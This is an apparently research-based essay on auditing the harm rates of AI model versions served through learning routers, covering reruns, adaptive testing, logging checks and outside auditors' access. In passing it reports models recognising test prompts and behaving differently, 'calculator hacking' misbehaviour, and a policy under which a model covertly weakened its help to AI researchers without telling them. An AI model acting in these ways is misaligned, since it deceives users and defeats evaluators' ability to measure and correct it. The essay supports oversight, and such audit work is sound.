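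Rerunning requests also helps with rare harms. If B replies harmfully to one request in 10,000, rerunning all million requests would produce about 100 harmful replies, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. A random share would have to cover 27% of traffic to get within 50%. The auditor can also oversample risky requests. If a quarter of the 25,000 reruns are sensitive requests, instead of a tenth, the weighted estimate's interval is 13% narrower. A live audit could only do this by sending more people with sensitive questions to B.

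Williams and colleagues used reruns to forecast the behaviour of new OpenAI models before release.

1. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic.
2. They kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest.
3. The new model wrote the next reply in a copy of the live environment.
4. An automated grader marked the reply, and after the release it marked live replies in the same way.

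The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with 7 of 13 for tests using deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change.

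An error of two to five times is far larger than the sampling error in the table above, and can be as large as the fivefold difference in harm between A and B. But part of the error comes from forecasting, which an auditor of current traffic doesn't have to do. To separate the causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The largest errors, including the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects a software mismatch, which it has since fixed.

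An auditor can test the copy by rerunning A on requests that A handled and comparing the harm rates. This would not reveal a fault that affects only B, so a small random share is still a useful check.

Some harms don't appear in a single reply that no user sees. A reviewer can see that medical advice is dangerous but not whether the user would have followed it. Users' reactions also help to locate problems. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's sentiment worsened were about twice as likely to break its rules for model behaviour. A rerun doesn't include these reactions.

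Reruns also miss effects that develop over several turns. A wrote most of the earlier replies in the log, so if B gradually leads people towards self-harm over ten messages, rerunning the tenth message of a conversation with A through B won't show it. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. Random routing of single requests has much the same weakness, since B replies in a conversation that A has shaped. To avoid this, the provider has to randomise whole conversations or users.

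The most serious gap concerns agents, which edit files, send messages and buy things. Rerunning an agent on live systems could cause the damage the audit is meant to measure, so the provider has to simulate those systems. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI staff's coding tasks, using a language model to generate the tools' responses. At first, when another model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. Few outside auditors could obtain all of these.

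Tests with realistic responses can also miss the consequences of an agent's actions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a screening system for customer-service agents that could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls. But it replaced every tool that changes something with a stand-in, so it didn't test delays, lasting changes or side effects.

Reruns need real conversations, but not all are available. The OpenAI study left out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed the company to use their data, so its rates describe only part of the traffic. Outsiders usually have no logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the misbehaviours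 most connected to agents than for the others.

An auditor can combine reruns with random routing by rerunning each request on B several times and using the results as the predicted risk in covariate adjustment. If the average predicted risk is 60% among requests where B would do harm, and the predictions are accurate, the interval from the random share becomes about 37% narrower. The estimate stays unbiased even if the reruns use a poor copy of the live environment.

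### Test prompts chosen by the auditor

An auditor who suspects a particular weakness can test for it directly. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show what such a search can prove, even if the auditor changes tactics and stops at will. They test the claim that the model meets a chosen standard in every group of requests above a minimum size against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a group where the model fails.

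The first test works like a series of bets against the model. Suppose the standard requires at least 90% of replies to be acceptable, and the auditor bets that the rate in some group is only 70%. The auditor draws requests at random from that group. Each bad reply multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each good one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the model meets the standard in every group, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Four bad replies in nine are enough to exceed that threshold.

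In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor who already knew where the simulated failure was needed as few as 15 to 25 observations, while auditors who had to search for it needed more. Rare harms also take more observations to detect. If the standard allows a 2% harm rate and B's rate on sensitive requests is 5.5%, even an auditor who bets on exactly the right rate needs roughly 140 replies.

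Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the second claim before the auditor has used up a preset search budget. Even then, a pass shows only that the chosen search strategy found no failure. In their simulations, audits using weak strategies often passed models that had one.

The method can't estimate average behaviour, because the prompts have no known probability of selection and the auditor therefore can't weight the results. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from medical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories, so an unweighted average of its sample would make the system look worse than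 it is.

Models may also detect that a prompt is a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each type of conventional test as evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of rerun ones. Drawing requests from the real logs of whichever group the auditor chooses should reduce this problem.

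Adaptive probes try to recover an average from targeted tests. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, combine existing logs with a limited number of new trials, aimed at situations that the agent will often meet but that the logs rarely contain. They measure the mismatch as

Ψ = Σ d²/q,

where d is the fraction of time the agent under audit would spend on each combination of situation and action, and q is that combination's share of the data. A perfect match gives Ψ = 1. Suppose there are two combinations, which the agent would meet 90% and 10% of the time, and the logs contain them 99% and 1% of the time. Then Ψ is 1.82. If new trials of the rare combination make up a tenth of the combined data, Ψ falls to almost exactly 1. The upper limit on the mean squared error is proportional to Ψ, so it falls by 45%.

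An agent has to reach a situation through its own actions, so the auditor can't place it directly in a chosen one. The method therefore estimates how actions lead from one situation to the next, chooses trials that can reach poorly covered situations, and updates its plan over about three rounds. It then weights each result by an estimate of d/q.

This gives the average that Zhou and colleagues can't provide, but the assumptions are demanding. What happens next must depend only on the current situation and action, the logs and trials must come from the same environment, and the auditor must know how likely the agent is to take each action. Li, Bi and Ding report that the method was more accurate than other ways of choosing trials in two simple simulated worlds and in a driving study based on Waymo data. For a language agent, the situation includes the whole conversation and everything its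 tools can reach, so estimating how often each situation occurs would be much harder. Running the trials on live systems also carries the usual risks.

### Inference without forced randomisation

An auditor who has only the router's own traffic can still compute valid intervals if B's harm rate is stable and the router does not choose by content. Each request that reaches B is then a fresh draw from the same distribution, whatever made the router send it. A confidence sequence indexed by the number of B's replies holds at every count simultaneously, including the count at which the router stops sending requests to B.

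*Demonstration Experiments* develops such sequences for many versions at once and a test that pools their results. The pooled test subtracts a threshold from each outcome, divides the difference by the version's standard deviation and sums the resulting values. If no version's true average exceeds its threshold, no routing strategy can make this sum grow on average. Both methods work with plain UCB and require only two initial trials of each version.

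The intervals are wide because the router controls how much data the auditor gets. In the running example, B's long-run minimum is about 1,300 replies. With that many, a confidence sequence extends about 0.8 percentage points either side of the estimate, six times as far as the ordinary interval under t^−0.24. About 13 of those replies would be harmful, so this width is itself approximate.

If the auditor knows the algorithm exactly, they can get a narrower interval. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) starts from a guess at B's true rate and simulates the whole experiment many times with the real algorithm. The method rejects the guess if B's measured average would be unusual among the simulated ones, and the interval consists of all the guesses that are not rejected. In the earlier two-trial example, half of the averages simulated with a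 true rate of 50% would be zero, so an observed average of zero would not rule out that rate.

The simulation also needs rates for the other versions, and using their measured averages can make the test unreliable. In one simple design, this raised the error rate by up to 12 percentage points. Cho and colleagues fix this by adding a small amount to those averages and shrinking that amount as data accumulate. Their intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of other methods, and narrowed most for options that the algorithm rarely chose. Because a learning router learns from satisfaction, an auditor's simulation would also have to reproduce how satisfaction and harm vary together.

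The method in *Exploration in the Limit* (Cho and Kallus, 2026) allows the choice of version to depend on the request, and in simulations it needed up to 33% fewer samples than existing methods. But it identifies the best version without estimating how good any version is. It also chooses the versions itself, so a provider would have to use it in place of the router.

All of these methods assume that outcomes come from fixed distributions, and *Exploration in the Limit* makes the same assumption about requests. When these assumptions fail, more data can make the answer more misleading. In the earlier drift example, the confidence sequence runs from about 0.4% to 0.8% and excludes the true average of 1.0%. If the router sends B all the ordinary requests and no sensitive ones, the interval is very precise, at 0.5% plus or minus 0.02 points, but it describes only the requests that B received.

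## Where the guarantee fails in practice and what an auditor must be able to check

The proof that weighted estimates are unbiased requires that the logged probabilities are accurate, each outcome depends only on the version that replied, that version stays the same, and the auditor has a harm mark for every reply. A live service can break any of these conditions, often for good reasons. The provider runs the draw and keeps the log, so the auditor needs independent ways to check both.

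### Rules that override the draw

A provider may override the router's choice because the chosen version is overloaded, the customer's price plan excludes it, or a safety rule reserves certain topics for another version. In OrcaRouter, Bao and colleagues use a reward formula that by default subtracts 0.5 when a version hits a rate limit, which is half the full range of the quality score.

Suppose B's logged routing probability is 1.8% over 100,000 requests late in the audit. B is short of capacity, so half of the requests drawn for B go to A instead, and B's true probability is 0.9%.

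| | Draws stand | A takes over half of B's draws |
|---|---|---|
| B's logged probability | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| B's true probability | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Replies from B | 1,800 | 900 |
| Harmful replies from B | 18 | 9 |
| Harmful replies after weighting by 1/0.018 | 1,000 | 500 |
| B's estimated harm rate | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A's estimate hardly moves, so the estimated difference between the versions falls from 0.8 percentage points to 0.3.

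A safety rule can damage an audit more than a capacity limit can. If the rule sends every sensitive request to A, B's true probability of receiving one is zero, whatever probability the log records. B's estimated harm rate would then be 0.45%, because the 4,500 harmful replies it would give to ordinary requests are divided by all one million requests. The auditor can only report B's rate on ordinary requests, which is 0.5%, and state that its rate on sensitive requests is unknown.

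The best remedy is to apply every rule before the draw. The system lists the versions eligible for the request, draws among them and logs the resulting probability. Even a minor rule can make the logged probabilities wrong if it is applied too late. Bao and colleagues offer an optional tie-breaker for pairs of versions whose scores are within 0.02 of each other, which picks the one with the better average reward in training. It cut the share of paraphrased prompts that went to a different model from 16.7% to 2.4%, but it can also change the router's pick from B to A. If the provider calculated the probabilities before applying it, B's logged probability would be 98.2% instead of the true 1.8%, and a reply from B would count once instead of 55 times. Their description of OrcaRouter includes no step for recording routing probabilities, so a provider would have to add one.

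Some failures happen after the draw, such as when B times out and A replies instead. The log should then record both the version drawn and the version that replied. The auditor can group requests by the version drawn, because the probability is correct for that version. This gives the harm rate when the service tries to use B. If A takes over a random half of B's draws, that rate is 0.6%, halfway between the two versions' rates.

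The auditor can recover the difference between the versions themselves by dividing the 0.4-point difference between the two groups by the fraction of B's draws that stood, which gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 points. Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It is valid if the draw affects harm only through the version that replies, and it covers only requests that B would manage to answer. If B tends to time out on long requests, the estimate covers few of them.

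### Replies that affect later turns

In a conversation, the version that writes one reply can affect the next. Suppose each reply from B makes the next reply 1 percentage point more likely to be harmful, whichever version writes it, perhaps because B endorses a false belief that the user then builds on. If B wrote every reply, the harm rate would be 2.0% on every turn after the first. But if the system picks a version separately for each request and picks B with probability 1.8%, A has almost always written the previous reply. The estimate for B is then about 1.02%, and nearly all the additional harm caused by B appears in A's replies.

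More data of the same kind won't help, because the chance that B writes all five replies in a five-turn conversation is 0.018⁵, or about one in 530 million.

The provider can instead draw a version once per conversation, at the first message, log its probability, and keep that version until the end. The auditor then judges the conversation as a whole, for instance by counting it as harmful if any reply is, and weights it once. The router can still learn between conversations. If the product remembers earlier conversations, the provider should draw once per user.

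This reduces precision somewhat, as keeping users on one version does. It can also randomise more traffic than the provider intended, as batches can. If t counts conversations of five requests each, a share of t^−0.24 covers about 70,300 of a million requests, compared with 47,800 when t counts single requests.

### When one user's version affects another user

An employee might paste B's advice into a document that a colleague's assistant later reads. An agent running on B might change a file that other agents need. In principle, each user's outcome could then depend on the version assigned to every user, so with two versions and 30 users there are more than a billion combinations to compare. Zhang and Wang (2024) prove in *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* that, without further restrictions, any algorithm can face a case in which regret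 grows in proportion to the number of rounds until the rounds outnumber the combinations.

Wang and colleagues carry the aims of the Mixture Adaptive Design into this setting. To make the problem manageable, they use two devices.

- An exposure mapping sorts each user's situation into a few categories, such as "at least half of this person's contacts have B".
- Clustering puts everyone in a group into the same category at the same time. With two categories and four users in two pairs, this leaves four combinations instead of sixteen.

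The confidence sequence then tracks the running difference between any two of the remaining combinations. As in the original design, outcomes don't have to come from a fixed distribution. The provider doesn't need to know who influences whom if exposure depends only on a user's group.

Each round assigns a version to every group, and the number of possible combinations of assignments must not exceed the number of rounds. A service that redraws once an hour has 8,760 rounds a year, which allows at most 13 groups with two versions. In a switchback design, the simplest case, everyone gets the same version in each round, so there are two combinations. Wang and colleagues point out that this design can't account for groups that would do best with different versions. It also exposes all users to B during B's rounds, which would be hard to justify if B might be dangerous.

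Assigning users by group assumes that advice from B does not spread between groups. If it does, the comparison is still distorted, though perhaps less than with separate draws for each user.

### Versions that change under the same name

A provider can change a version's weights, standing instructions, tools or safety filter without changing its name. Suppose B's harm rate is 1.5% until an update at request 500,000 and 0.5% afterwards. The weighted estimate is 1.0%, which is the correct average for "B" over the million requests but not B's harm rate before or after the update.

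One model name can also cover two behaviours at the same time. Anthropic's original policy for Claude Fable 5 was to recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make the model's help less effective without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). An auditor who didn't know about such a rule would average the two behaviours and might look for the cause of a difference in the wrong place.

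The log should therefore identify the exact build behind every reply, including its weights, instructions, tools, filters and settings. The auditor treats each new build as a new version. OrcaRouter has natural break points for this because its pool of models changes only between intervals.

A new build starts with no data, and the random share may already be small when it arrives. If the schedule continues after an update at request 500,000, the new B gets about 2,100 of the next 100,000 requests. Restarting the t^−0.24 schedule at t = 1 would give it about 4,150. The provider should commit to a restart rule before the audit, because otherwise it could choose when to restart after seeing the results.

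Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm. One solution is to allow a 2.5% error probability for the first build and halve it for each later one. The total then never exceeds 5%, however many updates there are, but later builds get wider intervals.

### Late and missing labels

Harm labels can take time, especially for difficult cases. Suppose reviewers pass 40% of B's harmful replies and 10% of its harmless ones to specialists, who haven't reviewed them yet. If the auditor counts unlabelled replies as harmless, B's estimated harm rate is 0.6%. If the auditor leaves them out, it is 0.67%. Both are well below the true 1.0%. As the specialists catch up, the estimate rises, so B appears to be getting worse although it hasn't changed.

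The comparison is also biased if reviewers find one version easier to judge. If A's labels are complete but 40% of B's harmful replies are counted as harmless, the measured difference is 0.4 points instead of 0.8.

When labels are merely late, the auditor can wait a fixed time, such as two weeks, before including any reply. Including each reply as soon as its label arrives would over-represent cases that are quick to judge.

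Labels that never arrive are harder to deal with. In this example, 10.3% of B's replies have no label. Without further assumptions, B's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if all the unlabeled replies are harmless, to 10.9%, if all of them are harmful. An audit of rare harm needs nearly complete labels, because even if only 1% were missing, the range would be one percentage point wide, as large as the rate.

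The most reliable way to correct for missing labels is to have specialists label a random sample of the unlabeled replies. B's 23,900 forced replies would include about 2,460 without a label, of which about 96 are harmful. If specialists label a random 500, they should find about 19 harmful replies, each of which counts as about 4.9 in the estimate. On average, this recovers the missing 96, provided the specialists manage to label all 500. They can't label conversations that users have deleted, so an automated judge should mark each reply before users can delete it.

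### Users who leave after a harmful reply

A harmful reply can also prevent the requests that would have followed it. Suppose a provider keeps 10,000 people on B, and each intends to send ten requests. A tenth of these people send only sensitive requests, and the rest send only ordinary ones.

| | Everyone stays | Users leave after a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100,000 | 95,900 |
| Harmful replies | 1,000 | 872 |
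| Harm rate per request | 1.0% | 0.91% |
| Users who receive at least one harmful reply | 8.7% | 8.7% |

B looks safer per request because it drives away the people it is most likely to harm. The error becomes far worse if the auditor studies only active users. Among people who sent all ten requests, the measured rate is about 0.08%, because anyone who received a harmful reply before the tenth request has already left.

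The proportion of users harmed is the same in both columns, since a user who leaves after the first harmful reply has still been harmed. An auditor can therefore randomise by user, follow each person for a fixed period, and keep everyone in the denominator, including those who left on the first day. Reporting how many users leave each version is also useful.

### What the auditor needs from the provider

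Most of these repairs depend on records that the provider controls. For the result to be independent, the auditor needs five things.

1. **The schedule, fixed in advance.** The provider should give the auditor the formula for the random share before the first request, along with the start date, the rule for restarts and the conditions for ending the audit. Otherwise it could end the audit after a favourable run or leave out a bad week.
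2. **The routing probability of every request.** The log must also cover requests that went to other versions, because the estimate divides by the total number.
3. **A way to confirm that the draws were random.** A log full of plausible probabilities doesn't show that the system used them.
4. **A count of requests per version.** The auditor can compare it with the number that the logged probabilities imply.
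5. **Assurance that forced requests are treated like others.** If forced requests get different treatment, the audit measures that treatment and not the service that ordinary users receive.

The provider can make the draws checkable with a cryptographic technique called commitment. It picks a secret random number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with any other number. The auditor then supplies a second random number. For each request, the software combines both numbers with the request's serial number and converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. If B's routing probability is 1.8%, B gets the request when the value is below 0.018. At the end of the audit, the provider reveals its secret number, and the auditor recalculates every draw.

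This also confirms the logged probabilities, as long as the system fixed each one before anyone could know the draw. But the provider knows both numbers during the audit and could work out future draws, so it must be unable to choose which request gets which serial number. Numbering requests as they arrive makes that choice harder, and so does taking the second number from an outside source that publishes a new one every minute.

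Counting is much simpler and needs no cryptography. In the running example, B should receive about 23,900 requests, with a standard deviation of

√Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ≈ 153.

The count should fall between about 23,600 and 24,200 in 95% of audits. If A received half of the requests drawn for B throughout the audit, B would get about 11,950 requests, 78 standard deviations below the expected count. Companies that run online experiments use a similar check and call a failure a sample ratio mismatch.

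A selective error may not show up in the total count. B gives only 239 harmful replies in the whole audit. If all of them disappeared from the log, B's estimated harm rate would be zero, but its total count would be only 1.6 standard deviations low, which could easily be chance. An unbroken sequence of serial numbers protects against this. The auditor should also count separately by hour, language and type of request. If a rule diverted 5% of B's sensitive requests, B's total count would be only 0.8 standard deviations low, but its count of sensitive requests would be 2.5 standard deviations low.

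Equal treatment is the hardest of the five to verify from data alone, particularly when B receives only forced requests and the auditor has no other replies to compare. The main safeguard is to design the system so that the parts that produce the reply don't receive information about whether a request was forced. They don't require it, since the weight is the same either way. An auditor can check this in the code and confirm that the same build and settings handle both kinds of request.

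The first four checks don't require anyone outside the company to read a conversation. A table of serial numbers, probabilities, versions and harm marks is enough to recalculate the estimate. Checking the harm marks requires some access to the text.

### The access auditors have in late 2026

Outside evaluators gained much deeper access to leading AI companies in the autumn of 2026, but most of that access is to models and internal tests. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself. This is a reason to extend access to those controls and procedures, including the router.

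Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, looks the most promising for a traffic audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as employee-like. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools much as the company's own risk teams do. That access might include routing logs, if the company keeps any. But a random share has to be in place before the traffic arrives, so access can't create one afterward.

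OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as offering access to source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. However, the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, whereas a harm audit of routed traffic would concern the public service.

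The assessors also see only what OpenAI lets them see. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff spend six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations, and transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce may report publicly which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a team of six on a four-month pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI narrowed the work, possibly so much that Apollo can't reach a definite finding.

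If the provider chooses which 90% of the log to share, an auditor can't correct a weighted estimate for the missing 10%, because nobody knows the probability that a given record was left out.

A company may also restrict what an auditor can publish. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers. A routing log contains no model secrets of that kind, but it reveals how much traffic the service has and which versions the router prefers. If the company removed the log from a published harm audit, readers could not recalculate the result and would have to trust the auditor.

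The closest existing model for studying user traffic may be a pilot in which outside researchers designed studies of how people use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company collected the data for three research groups, which then did their own analysis. Each group's sample held about 250,000 conversations, but the researchers never received raw transcripts, and the data excluded business and API customers (Captain Compliance, *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*).

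A harm audit could work in a similar way. If a service randomly chose a version once per conversation and gave B a probability of 1.8%, a random sample of 250,000 conversations would include about 4,500 with B. If 1% of those were harmful, there would be about 45 harmful conversations, and the interval would extend about 0.29 percentage points on either side of the estimated rate. The company would have to add the version and its probability to each record and let the auditor verify both.

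### Legal duties and current practice

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act come close to addressing this problem. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime.

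A router that learns from replies and then decides which ones to collect could plausibly create such a feedback loop. A random share would be one way to measure the resulting bias, and its log could form part of the monitoring data. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, such as certain tools for hiring or credit scoring, and a general chatbot isn't automatically one. Neither article mentions routing probabilities or random traffic, and Article 72 places the monitoring duty on the provider, not an independent auditor.

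Under the Act's original text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. An auditor should check whether the delay has taken effect before relying on either set of dates.

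The terms Transluce has published don't require OpenAI to log routing probabilities or to keep a random share. The Mixture Adaptive Design has mostly been a subject of methods research. Neither Liang and Bojinov's paper nor Molitor and Gold's extension reports a safety audit of a live AI service.
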